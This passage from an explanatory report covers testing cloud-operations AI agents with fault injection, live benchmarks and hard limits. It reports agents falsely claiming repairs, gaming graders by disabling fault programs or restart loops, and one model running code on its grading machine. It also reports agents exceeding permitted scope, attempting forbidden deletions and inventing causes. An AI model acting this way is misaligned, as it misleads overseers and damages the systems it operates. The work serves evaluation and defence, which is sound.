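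AgentChaos, a tool that alters the language model's replies, produced a similar result with 65 fault configurations and five agent systems. Agents usually noticed server errors and timeouts and tried again. Cutting a reply to 30% of its length did more damage, because the next step treated the fragment as complete. Automatic diagnosis later identified truncation in only 4.3% of cases.

Messages between agents have the same weakness. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, injecting faults into requests for action, observations from tools, and evidence passed to a later agent. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble, and this share was 76.2% when part of the message was missing.

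Gupta's results seem to contradict this, but the differences are too small to rank the faults. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% when tools rejected calls for exceeding a rate limit. Each percentage comes from 80 runs, so the largest gap, between timeouts and rate limits, is four runs. The tasks were also short and simple, such as booking a meeting. In other tests, rewording the request lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, which is more harm than most of these faults did.

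A team with time for only a few experiments should start with the stale metric and the false report of success. An engineer will probably notice an agent that stops at an error message, but may not notice one that closes an incident based on bad data.

### Whether a larger model copes better

Iannillo and colleagues tested agents on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. To choose realistic faults, they classified 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public projects and injected each kind of fault in proportion to how often people had reported it. About 71% of the injected faults were explicit error messages, and 91% were the kind that last until someone repairs the tool. They combined 25 tasks with two models, three agent frameworks, three conditions and three repetitions, for 1,350 runs.

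Faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Much of this drop was probably unavoidable, because if a necessary tool is permanently broken, the agent can't complete the task and can at best report the problem. The score therefore doesn't measure how well an agent behaves when it can't succeed, which is what the shop most needs to know.

The paper's subtitle says that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance", but the evidence for this is thin, partly because both models tested come from the same family. The larger model, with 120 billion parameters, completed 91.1% of the runs with faults. The smaller one, with 20 billion, completed 95.6%, but about half of this gap existed without faults. To separate robustness from general ability, the researchers also compared how much of its normal score each model kept when faults were injected. They found almost no difference,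 but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, where 1 would mean a model's entire normal score, so either model could have a considerable advantage.

There is somewhat better evidence that the arrangement of agents matters more than the choice of model. Zhou and colleagues found that agents in a flat structure succeeded in 53.0% of runs with communication faults, compared with 3.3% in a sequence and 3.2% in a hierarchy. Changing to the flat structure rescued 19% to 27% of failed cases, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%. The flat structure helped mainly when the final agent had another way to get the missing evidence. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that designs with a feedback loop neutralised over 40% of the faults that brought down linear ones.

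AgentChaos goes further and says that the ranking of agent systems by robustness is identical for all four language models tested, but its own figures contradict this. MapCoder, which passes work along a fixed pipeline, came last with every model, losing 46 to 49 percentage points on a programming test. But EvoMAC was the most robust of the four systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came third with each of the other models.

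A more elaborate loop isn't always better either. In Gupta's tests, an agent that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also wrote critiques of its own failures recovered from 35 of 52.

These results give the shop another reason to let its reviewer read the metrics directly and to require a check after each change. The team can test both measures with the faults in its table before paying for a larger model.

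### When the agent doesn't know whether it acted

If the agent requests a rollback and never gets a reply, the rollback may or may not have happened. Repeating the request is safe if the command is idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. "Run release 41" is idempotent, but "go back one release" isn't, because repeating it could take the system back two releases.

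Even with idempotent commands, a crash can leave a repair unfinished, because repairs often have several steps. The agent might switch off the program that publishes new releases, roll checkout back, and then switch the program on again with corrected settings. If the agent crashes after the second step, repeating the rollback does no harm, but the release program stays off. Unless someone recorded the plan, the next run will have no record of the third step, and the shop may go for days without security fixes.

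Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured the difference between preventing repeated actions and recovering from an interruption. The experiment used single actions, such as adding an alert to a list or updating a ticket. Xu collected 96 proposed actions from language models for 24 invented cases, then replayed them through several versions of the software that executes an agent's actions. No model ran during the tests, so all differences came from the software and the faults. Xu tested each version with faults such as a crash just after the action or a lost reply, and a separate record at the target system showed what had happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

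The full version works in this order:

1. It checks that the agent has permission.
2. It writes the intended action to a ledger, a record that survives a crash.
3. It sends the action with an identifier, and the target ignores a second request with the same identifier.
4. It marks the action as complete once it has saved evidence of the result.
5. After a crash, it asks the target whether the action took effect. If the target can't tell, the case stays open.

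These are the Linux results when the reply to a completed action was lost or late, out of 100 trials for each version:

| Version | Repeated the action | Couldn't tell what had happened | Finished in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler versions | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Full version without step 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Full version | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The paper's title comes from the version in the middle row, which never did anything twice but also never found out whether the action had happened. The simpler versions have no recovery procedure, so their zeros in the last column follow from their design.

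In other trials, Xu removed the ledger and some functions that depend on it. Without them, all 170 completed actions in one group had no final record, and successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300. Because Xu removed several functions together, the experiment can't show which of them was essential.

The simpler versions repeated every lost request to add an alert or update a ticket. They never repeated a change to a case's status, because the target accepted one only if the case still had the expected earlier status. The shop could make rollbacks conditional in the same way, so that a second copy of the command "if checkout is running release 42, switch to 41" would do nothing.

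The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. That could rule it out for a busy payment system, but the alert agent handles thirty cases a week, so an extra second wouldn't matter. The more serious drawback for the shop is that the full version doesn't finish an action without saved evidence. When Xu made the evidence saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. A full disk could both trigger an alert and prevent the agent from recording its repair, so the ledger should be on a separate system.

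The paper is a preprint by a single author, who also built the target system, and all tests ran on one machine at a time. It shows how one design behaves when a single action is interrupted. Applying it to a repair with several steps takes an additional rule, which the shop might write like this:

```
Before each step:
  1. Record the case, the remaining steps and the exact command.
  2. Send the command with a unique identifier.
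After a crash or a missing reply:
  3. Read the actual state of the service.
  4. If the command took effect, go on to the next step.
     If it didn't, send it again with the same identifier.
     If the state is unclear, call the engineer.
```

To test the rule, the team can stop the agent after each step in turn and check whether the next run finishes the repair.

### How the error reaches the model

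After a failed tool call, the agent has to decide whether to try again, correct the call or stop. Both the wording of the error and its place in the conversation affect this decision. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They varied whether the error stayed in the tool's reply or came in a new message, whether a sentence of guidance accompanied it, and whether the failed call remained in the conversation.

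Repeating the call was the right response to a temporary error, but when the error stayed in the tool's reply, five of six medium-sized models did so in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. Removing the failed call from the conversation caused severe problems with stopping in Llama models. Keeping the call and adding a new message with the error and some guidance avoided these problems, though this didn't work best for every model.

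On ToolMaze, a benchmark with broken tools, the new message raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It produced no measurable gain on a second benchmark, which mixes visible failures with silently corrupted data, where there is no error message to improve. The study supplied the correct next action in the guidance, so it measured whether models follow good advice, not whether they can diagnose an error themselves.

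The guidance for temporary errors tells the model that repeating the call will probably work. This is good advice for a log search but risky for a rollback that timed out, because the first request may have gone through. Woo and colleagues give a similar warning about actions with side effects. The shop's rollback tool could instead return the message: "No confirmation received. Check which release is running before you repeat this." Since the wording can change the agent's behaviour, the team should repeat its timeout experiments whenever it edits the message.

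### How many runs are enough

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance of succeeding in all of eight independent runs. Researchers call the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k. Gupta measured it for k = 2 and found that, on travel bookings without injected faults, one agent succeeded in 87.5% of single runs and in both runs 75% of the time, close to the 76.6% expected if the runs were independent.

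The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of success. An agent that always handles nine kinds of alert correctly and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but eight runs on the same alert would all succeed or all fail. The shop should therefore repeat each case several times and report the cases separately. A case that always fails points to a missing tool or a wrong instruction, while one that fails occasionally needs a safeguard outside the model.

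For rare failures, the team based its occurrence scores on 3/n, the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. The bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/n because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. Thirty clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 10%, and a claim that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure in those 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%. At thirty alerts a week, the shop would need almost two years of live alerts to collect that many runs.

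Fault injection can greatly shorten testing, because every test contains the rare condition. With ordinary alerts, the team would need about 2,340 clean runs to support the worksheet's rate for scaling on stale metrics, one in 780. Suppose the telemetry shows that metrics are stale during one alert in a hundred (an invented figure). The agent then meets the worksheet's rate if it makes the mistake in less than 12.8% of stale-metric cases. About 24 clean runs with injected stale metrics would support that. The result depends on the one-in-a-hundred figure and doesn't cover wrong scaling from other causes.

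Repeating the same few cases doesn't provide independent evidence about new ones, as Xu openly acknowledges. For the lost replies, a test that treats every trial as independent gives a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ for the difference in repeated actions. But the trials came from only 12 cases, of which eight favoured the full version and four showed no difference. A test on the cases gives a p-value of about 0.008, or 0.10 after correcting for 13 comparisons. Likewise, if the shop runs 100 different alerts 30 times each and the agent always treats the same alert the same way, the 3,000 runs count as only 100, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

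### What an injected fault leaves out

An injected fault starts suddenly, in a place someone chose, and usually ends with the test. Many real faults develop slowly. In the payment service whose cache has no size limit, memory fills up over hours or days. If the team imitates this by filling the memory at the start of a test, a restart will look like a success because the test ends before the memory fills again. Benchmarks in which an agent must repair a broken service can have the same flaw if they end too soon.

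Real incidents also combine faults in ways testers may not think of. AgentChaos reports that some combinations reduced MapCoder's success rate by up to 86 percentage points, far more than its average loss. The team can test pairs of faults from its table, but even six faults make 15 pairs, and varying the timing adds more cases.

The mix of faults in a study may differ from the mix in a working cloud. Iannillo and colleagues took their faults from public bug reports, and people mostly report problems that persist long enough to describe. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred in their experiment were temporary or intermittent, so the study provides almost no evidence about brief network problems. *When Agentic Executions Fail* includes only faults that leave evidence in the telemetry. That restriction makes sense for a test of diagnosis, but it excludes the faults that would be hardest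 to find in production.

Some failures start in the agent's own reasoning, even when every tool works. A proxy can supply a misleading log line, but it can't make the agent settle on the first explanation or misread the name of a backup directory. To find these failures, the team needs to run varied cases with correct data, repeated often enough for the mistakes to appear. It also needs some long tests. For example, it could leave the faulty payment release running in staging for two days, let the agent answer each alert, and see whether the agent still restarts the service at the fifth alert.

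## Testing the agent on simulated incidents

Researchers use live tests to check whether an agent can take an incident from the first alert to a working service, since altering one tool's reply tests only a single reaction. They deploy a realistic application, break it, let the agent diagnose and repair it, and then inspect the system.

### How a live test works

For the shop's agent, a live test might run like this (all details are invented):

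1. The team starts a copy of the shop in a new Kubernetes cluster, sends it steady artificial traffic and records the normal error rate and delays.
2. It deploys the payment release whose cache has no size limit and waits until checkout slows down.
3. The agent gets the alert and has an hour to work with its usual tools.
4. Once the agent closes the case or runs out of time, a script it can't see checks the services, orders and settings while the traffic continues.
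5. The team deletes the cluster, so that the next run starts from the same state.

The script can't rely on the agent's own report. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) set up a database fault that a separate process restored about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent still reported the fault as resolved. Each time, it had tried a write that happened to succeed just before the fault came back. The checks on the system rejected all 11 reports.

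Checks on the system can also be too easy to pass, as in two live benchmarks from 2025 that newer ones built on. AIOpsLab, which runs demonstration applications on Kubernetes, accepts a repair if every service is up afterwards. ITBench, which also covers other kinds of IT work, accepts one if the alert clears. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that a loop that restarts containers can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing anything. In both benchmarks, an agent can also find the program that causes the fault and switch it off.

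### One incident at a time

SREGym, published in May 2026, has 90 problems, 34 of them taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench. The agent first submits a written diagnosis and then attempts a repair. A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault began, what it was and what it affected. Its verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Programs check the repair by looking at users' requests and the state of the cluster.

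Clark and colleagues tested STRATUS, the agent that can undo its own changes, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each ran every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances such as a container that crashes and comes back. These are the success rates in percent:

| Agent and model | Diagnosis, quiet | Diagnosis, noise | Repair, quiet | Repair, noise |
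|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 40.4 | 41.9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 | 62.6 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 63.7 | 61.9 |

Noise made diagnosis worse for all four pairs. Clark and colleagues conclude that repair is more robust. Three of the pairs fit that conclusion, but the largest drop in the table is in repair, for STRATUS with Sonnet. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the incident. In several cases they found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were pursuing.

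Thirteen problems involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack, such as failing hardware or an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Without noise, Codex both diagnosed and repaired 57.8% of the older problems but only 15.4% of these. In one of them, a disk returned occasional read errors, but STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never proposed checking the disk. Thirteen problems are too few for precise figures. Claude Code's combined success rate on them was 28.2% without noise and 48.7% with it, and the noise is unlikely to have helped.

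The agents also repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, depending on the pair and the noise. Sometimes an agent noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. In other cases it applied a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom and never found the cause. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood the problem.

### Sixty faults in one run

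In production, new incidents can start before the agent has resolved earlier ones. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) injected about sixty faults into a live application over an hour, then let the run continue for another half hour. Some faults came from code changes that had passed their unit tests, as real defects often do. About six faults were active at a time, with peaks of 10 or 11, and each lasted four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removed it.

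Every two minutes, the agent starts up with the full list of alerts and its own notes, and has 110 seconds to work. Nobody tells it that an incident has begun. For each fault, it can pass three stages. It correlates the fault if it assigns at least one of the fault's alerts to a matching incident. It locates the fault if it names the exact service and the faulty item, such as a setting or a release. It repairs the fault if the service recovers and stays healthy before the benchmark intervenes.

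A later stage counts only if the agent has passed the earlier ones. If C of F faults are correlated, L of those are also located and R of those are also repaired, then

score = 100 × (C + L + R) / (3 × F)

Suppose an agent correlates 40 of 60 faults, locates 20 of those, and repairs 3 of the 20. Its score is 100 × 63/180 = 35. If it attempts a single forbidden operation, such as reading a protected secret, the benchmark halves the score to 17.5. An agent that correlated every fault and did nothing else would score 33.3, so an agent can get a middling score without repairing anything.

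Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of them with two inexpensive language models. Where the table has two figures, the first is for Kimi K2.5 and the second for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Method | How it works | Score | Faults repaired | Intervention risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Fixed rules group the alerts; one model call per round plans repairs | 41.3 / 31.3 | 1.7% / 1.7% | 0.014 / 0 |
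| Runbook | A fixed table links each alert to an action; no language model | 33.5 | 2.4% | 0.028 |
| ORBIT | An agent that keeps a record of open incidents | 25.6 / 25.9 | 0 / 0 | No actions |
| ReAct | An agent that alternates reasoning and tool calls | 25.4 / 16.3 | 0.6% / 0 | 0.217 / 0.349 |
| RAG | Retrieves telemetry, then plans everything in one model call | 23.5 / 8.2 | 0 / 0 | 0.015 / 0 |
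| OpsMem | A diagnosis method with memory, plus a simple repair step | 19.8 / 21.0 | 0 / 0 | 0.200 / 0 |
| COCA | A diagnosis method that uses source code, plus the same repair step | 19.6 / 28.0 | 2.3% / 1.1% | 0.051 / 0.103 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 13.4 / 14.3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Codex | Coding agent | 8.1 / 20.4 | 1.1% / 2.3% | 0.171 / 0.104 |
| OpenSRE | Open-source operations agent | 3.7 / 8.3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.158 |

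The method with the best score uses ordinary rules to group alerts, and the method that ranked second with Kimi K2.5 uses no language model. Only Keep-agent took any faults through all three stages, one of 57 with Kimi and two of 59 with Luna. The exact ranking is not very reliable, because each score is the average of three runs, one per application. When Tian and colleagues ran ReAct on one application with different fault schedules, its score ranged from 7.3 to 20.1.

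Intervention risk is the share of an agent's actions that were out of bounds:

risk = (actions outside the affected services + forbidden attempts) / (executed actions + forbidden attempts)

If the shop's agent made 20 changes, two of them to services unaffected by the incident, and also tried once to delete a volume, its risk would be (2 + 1)/(20 + 1), or about 14%. The formula gives a needless restart the same weight as an attempt to delete the order records, so the shop should report forbidden attempts separately. An agent can also avoid risk by doing very little (Claude Code had a risk of zero and repaired nothing), so the shop should report repairs next to the risk.

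Agents rarely made repairs, partly because they had little time. With Kimi K2.5, the methods that correlated many faults took about two and a half to three minutes to notice one. If a fault lasted four minutes, that left about one more round to find the cause and fix it. As faults accumulated, the agents also wrote more reports without taking more action. ReAct's report calls rose from about 4 to 35 per round, while its calls to read telemetry rose only from 9 to 14.

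When the agents did act, they usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. With Kimi, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions targeted a service with an active fault that ReAct never repaired. In another run, Claude Code identified a service that needed a faulty release rolled back, but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. By the time it rolled back the release, the fault had two minutes left, which wasn't enough.

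ReAct repaired half of the faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten. Those shorter runs also left each fault in place until the end, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the lighter load. The shop has thirty alerts a week rather than sixty faults an hour, so a score of 41.3 is of little use for predicting performance on an ordinary day. It is more relevant to a day when one network failure sets off dozens of alerts.

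Tian and colleagues also counted failed and slow requests and compared each run with one in which no agent acted. With Kimi K2.5, RAG led to about 50% more of these requests than having no agent, while with Luna it led to slightly fewer. The shop should include the same comparison in its own tests, because waiting for an engineer to wake up is better than using an agent that makes an outage worse.

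### Repairs that have to last

Among these live tests, Incident-Arena, from October 2026, covers the newest models and applies the strictest checks. Its 20 tasks run on open-source business software, including the online-shop platform Saleor, and on a chat system modelled on Slack. A repair must pass two gates. The outcome gate measures errors, delays and completed requests during three minutes of fresh traffic after the agent has stopped. The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair holds, and checks that the agent left protected data intact and stayed within its permitted scope.

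The service recovered in 71% of the 3,000 runs, but only 38% of all runs passed both gates. A benchmark that checked only for recovery would have reported a success rate nearly twice as high. Averaged over all settings for reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra passed 59.0% of its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44.0%, while the other seven models ranged from 25.6% to 39.3%. Because there were so few tasks, the 95% interval for Astra is wide (43.0% to 74.3%), and its lead over Opus 5.5 could be due to chance. The paper gives three different figures for the best single setting (60.0%, 64.3% and 65%), so the averages are safer to cite. Astra's estimated chance of passing the same task five times in a row was only 33%.

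These rates are lower than SREGym's best repair rate of 78.5%, but the tasks differ and Incident-Arena requires more of the agent, so the gap doesn't mean that newer models are worse at repairs.

Most agents found the first correct action within minutes. In 55% of the runs with a usable record, the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but only 59% of those runs passed. Of the 672 that didn't, about half failed because the agent stopped before the service had recovered, often with a backlog or duplicate records still in the system. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, for example because the agent fixed a connection limit and then raised it above the permitted maximum. The pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost per run more than doubled.

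This suggests that after a repair, the shop's agent should watch the service under load, clear the queue the fault left behind, and change nothing else. A more capable model won't necessarily do this without being told.

Comparisons with people are rare. Fu and colleagues cite one from DBA-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for database operations. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

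### Correct diagnoses without the evidence

An agent can name the right cause without evidence for it. If the payment service causes most of the shop's slowdowns, an agent that always blames payment will often be right, but it will be wrong whenever the database is at fault. The team won't learn this from a score that counts only correct answers.

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) tested 11 models on 500 cases. The faults were injected, so the researchers knew where each one began and could trace its effects step by step to the symptom. On average, the agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases. They connected it to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5% of cases, so about one in five correct answers lacked that support. They named every cause, with no incorrect additions, in only 20.7% of cases. This last figure measures completeness more than lucky guessing,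 since an agent that finds one of two causes fails the test even if its reasoning is sound.

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap. They recorded 754 faults in two demonstration applications and replayed the recordings to 11 models, which could choose what to look up. The best models named the right component and type of fault in 78% of cases on one application and 68% on the other. GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without collecting all the necessary evidence in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases. Some agents submitted the right answer without tracing the failure to the affected service. An agent that skips evidence may not be guessing, because an experienced engineer may also recognise a fault from two or three signs. But without that evidence, nobody can check the diagnosis before acting on it, which matters if the next step is a rollback.

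The evidence an agent collects also helps explain its failures. *Beyond Fault Localization* (August 2026) studied 5,000 investigations and found that unsuccessful agents more often strayed from the affected services or left decisive evidence unused. A prototype built to counter the recurring mistakes improved accuracy in all fourteen set-ups tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

Agents can also name too many causes, or name one when nothing is wrong. ITBench-AA, a version of ITBench with recorded evidence, penalises additional wrong causes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% at the benchmark's launch in May 2026, and that GPT-5.5 scored about 46%. GPT-5.5 took 31 turns on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. ORCA-bench, published in July 2026, adds 195 cases without any fault to its 884 incidents. Fu and colleagues report that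 the weakest model tested on it invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. An agent that can make changes may then try to fix the cause it invented.

In another study that Fu and colleagues cite, models proposed an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. The shop therefore needs separate scores for the diagnosis, the evidence behind it and the repair.

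### Building a private test

The top agent in a public ranking may not be the best one for the shop. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) chose diagnosis methods by their results on other systems. This picked the lower-scoring method on up to 5 of 11 subsystems, with a loss of up to 24.8 percentage points. Companies' own reports aren't conclusive either. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that every production result it reviewed came from the operator that had built the agent, and that nobody had replicated one independently.

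The shop can build its own test from its postmortems:

1. Choose about twenty varied incidents from the past two years. Include a few false alarms, where the agent should change nothing, and a few incidents beyond its tools, where it should call an engineer.
2. Recreate the fault and let the symptoms follow. If a bad release slowed payment, deploy that release. If the team merely delays payment's network traffic with a testing tool, the only real repair is to switch off the tool.
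3. Give the agent what the on-call engineer had at the time, including that day's runbook.
4. Write the checks before the first run. They should cover the orders, the error rate under traffic, the state after a restart and any changes to other services. For the diagnosis, list the facts the agent must have established, and accept any sensible way of finding them.
5. Test the checks. The engineers' actual repair must pass. Doing nothing must fail, except on the false alarms, and so must a script that restarts every service.
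6. Run each case several times, and set some cases aside that nobody looks at while improving the agent.

The agent must not be able to reach the program that grades it. In an earlier version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the grading machine instead of completing the task.

Researchers disagree about whether to test agents on live systems or recordings. Wang and colleagues argue that the same injected fault can vary in severity between live runs, so two agents may not face the same problem. Clark and colleagues reply that a recording leaves out much of what a test should measure, because the agent can't try something and see how the system responds. Both points are fair, so the shop can use recordings to compare two versions of the agent's prompt and live runs to judge its repairs. Recordings also cover incidents that the team can no longer recreate. However, Zhao and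 colleagues warn that hindsight affects replays of past incidents. For example, the team may have saved only the logs that turned out to matter.

Contamination, in which a model has already seen the test or its answers, inflates scores. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their three public applications and say that newly written faults reduce it but don't remove it. The shop's incidents are private, but the answers can still leak. If the agent can search the company's documents, it may find the postmortem, and today's runbook probably contains a paragraph that someone added because of the incident. Rewriting the prompt after each failed case has a similar effect because the prompt is gradually fitted to the test cases, so the team needs other cases that it has set aside.

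Clean injected faults also make the agent look more capable than it is. Many tests inject one fault into an otherwise quiet system, and the designers choose faults with obvious symptoms. Tian and colleagues accepted a code or configuration change into their catalogue only if it caused frequent server errors, a burst of error messages or a restart within five minutes. A release that charged one customer in a thousand the wrong amount would not have qualified, though it would do the shop real harm. The team should therefore add some quiet faults, let some incidents overlap, and replay the harmless disturbances that its production system generates every day.

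Twenty incidents is still a small sample. Even if they were typical and the agent handled all of them correctly, the 3/n rule would only support a failure rate below about 15%. The sample also doesn't include the loss of the order volumes, which has never happened, so the team has to write that case from its worksheet, with a full disk, an urgent alert and a volume that looks safe to delete.

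## Setting limits and deciding whether to release the agent

If the agent deletes the volume in that test, adding "never delete a storage volume" to its prompt is the quickest response and will probably make deletions rarer, but it won't reliably prevent them. The model reads the instruction together with the alert, the runbook and thousands of log lines, any of which may influence the next command more. The agent may also fail to recognize that the instruction applies, like the agent in He and Yu's example that mistook live restore points for unfinished backups. A limit has to work even when the model produces the worst command its tools can express, so it has to be enforced outside the model.

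### Limits outside the model

The team can turn most of its findings into limits of this kind. For the shop, they might look like this (all details are invented):

| Finding | Limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The old token permits deleting volumes | Narrow token: the agent gets its own account, which covers four services and no deletions | Harmful commands that the agent needs for its work, such as restarts |
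| A valid command reaches the wrong environment | Separate environments: staging and production have different cloud accounts and tokens | The wrong service in the right environment |
| Someone or something else deletes a volume | Delayed deletion: the provider keeps the volume for seven days and alerts an engineer | A program overwrites the data without deleting the volume |
| The backups share a volume with the orders | Isolated backups: a second account, which the agent can't reach, holds a copy | The shop loses the orders since the last copy |
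| A configuration edit has unexpected effects | Dry run: the tool simulates every edit and rejects those that produce errors | Effects that appear only under real traffic |
| The agent restarts a service again and again | Rate limit: two restarts per service per hour | Two harmful restarts |
| Scaling or a rollback makes matters worse | Automatic rollback: a script reverses the change if errors rise within five minutes | Five minutes of harm, and anything the script can't reverse |

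The narrow token isn't enough, because the agent could still use the configuration tool to start a container under an account that has permission to delete volumes. The platform engineer should remove that permission from every account that doesn't need it. The configuration tool should also accept only a short list of settings, which excludes the startup command and the account. The restart tool has to keep the count for the rate limit, because each alert starts the agent afresh, with no memory of earlier restarts.

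Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, build this kind of separation into the agent system itself. One component plans the investigation but doesn't interact with the cloud. A second can only read, a third can make changes using only commands from an approved list, and a fourth condenses the output for the planner. AOI solved 66.3% of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the previous best system. The researchers credit the separation for the improvement, but AOI also condenses and remembers evidence differently, so the result mainly suggests that restricting changes needn't make an agent less capable. The planner, a language model, still decides when to make a change, so only the list of commands is a limit in the strict sense.

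The team should repeat its tests after adding the limits, because an agent may behave differently when the system rejects its commands. Published scores can't replace these tests. Fu and colleagues point out that most live benchmarks let agents use general Kubernetes commands or privileged actions.

Strict limits will sometimes block a repair that the shop urgently needs. For these cases, He and Yu recommend an emergency override for people, with strong authentication, a log, a rate limit and a review afterwards. The agent's account must have no access to it.

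### Undoing changes that make things worse

The automatic rollback in the table covers one change at a time, but many repairs take several. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, define a safety rule for such sequences, called Transactional No-Regression (TNR). It treats a repair as a transaction, a group of commands that the system either keeps or undoes as a whole:

1. The agent records the current state and its severity.
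2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, or if the system has crashed, a separate component undoes them in reverse order.

Severity is a weighted sum of active alerts, violated service targets and lost capacity:

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violations + w₃ × unhealthy machines

With invented weights of 1 for each alert and 3 for each violation or unhealthy machine, six alerts, two violations and one unhealthy machine give a severity of 15. In one of the paper's examples, severity is 15 before an upgrade, rises to 24 when the agent stops the old copies, and reaches 30 because the new version is faulty. The system undoes the upgrade, and severity returns to 15. In another example, emptying a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18, but severity then falls to 9 and the system keeps the changes.

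TNR guarantees that, between transactions, the severity never exceeds its value when the incident was detected. This holds because reading changes nothing, a transaction that the system keeps can't have raised the severity, and an undone one restores the earlier state. The agent can therefore try an ambitious repair without leaving the system worse off if it fails. TNR doesn't guarantee that any repair will work. It also doesn't limit the harm during a transaction, so customers experience the severity of 30 even though other agents never see it.

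The guarantee depends on three assumptions, which the shop meets only in part:

- **One writer at a time.** STRATUS uses a lock so that only one of its agents can make changes. In the shop, engineers and the program that publishes releases also make changes, and the lock would have to cover them too.
- **Faithful undo.** Undoing a transaction must restore the earlier state exactly. STRATUS saves the old state of each Kubernetes resource it changes. It rejects commands that it can't undo or replaces them with ones that it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for effects on outside systems.
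- **Bounded risk.** A transaction can contain only a limited number of commands. This doesn't directly limit its duration, since a single restart may take several minutes, so the shop would need a time limit as well.

The proof also assumes that severity changes only when an agent acts. During a sale, rising traffic could trigger new alerts just after a good repair, and the rule would undo the repair. When traffic falls at night, a useless change could look like a success.

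Severity also covers only the problems that monitoring detects. If restarting the payment service cleared the alert but left the faulty cache in place, TNR would therefore keep the restart. The shop could wait an hour and check the memory again before accepting the repair, but the lock would block every other change during that time.

On AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to the ability to undo a failed attempt and try another. Both benchmarks count some repairs as successful even though the fault remains, so the figure doesn't measure how often the repairs lasted. STRATUS also relies on an instruction to the agent to do a dry run where possible. The shop's configuration tool does a dry run automatically, whether or not the model follows the instruction.

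### Actions with no undo

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, divide the effects of an agent's tools into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. In the shop, changing the number of copies is reversible. A duplicate charge is compensatable, because the shop can refund it, but the customer will still have seen it. These effects are irreversible:

- A restart ends requests in progress and erases the evidence in memory.
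- An email reaches customers.
- A password appears in a ticket that outsiders can read.
- A program deletes or overwrites data that has no other copy.
- A faulty release charges customers' cards, and the bank declines some payments that the customers never retry.

Even a rollback, which most people would call reversible, can have the last effect. The team can restore the software, but not the sales it lost while the wrong version was running.

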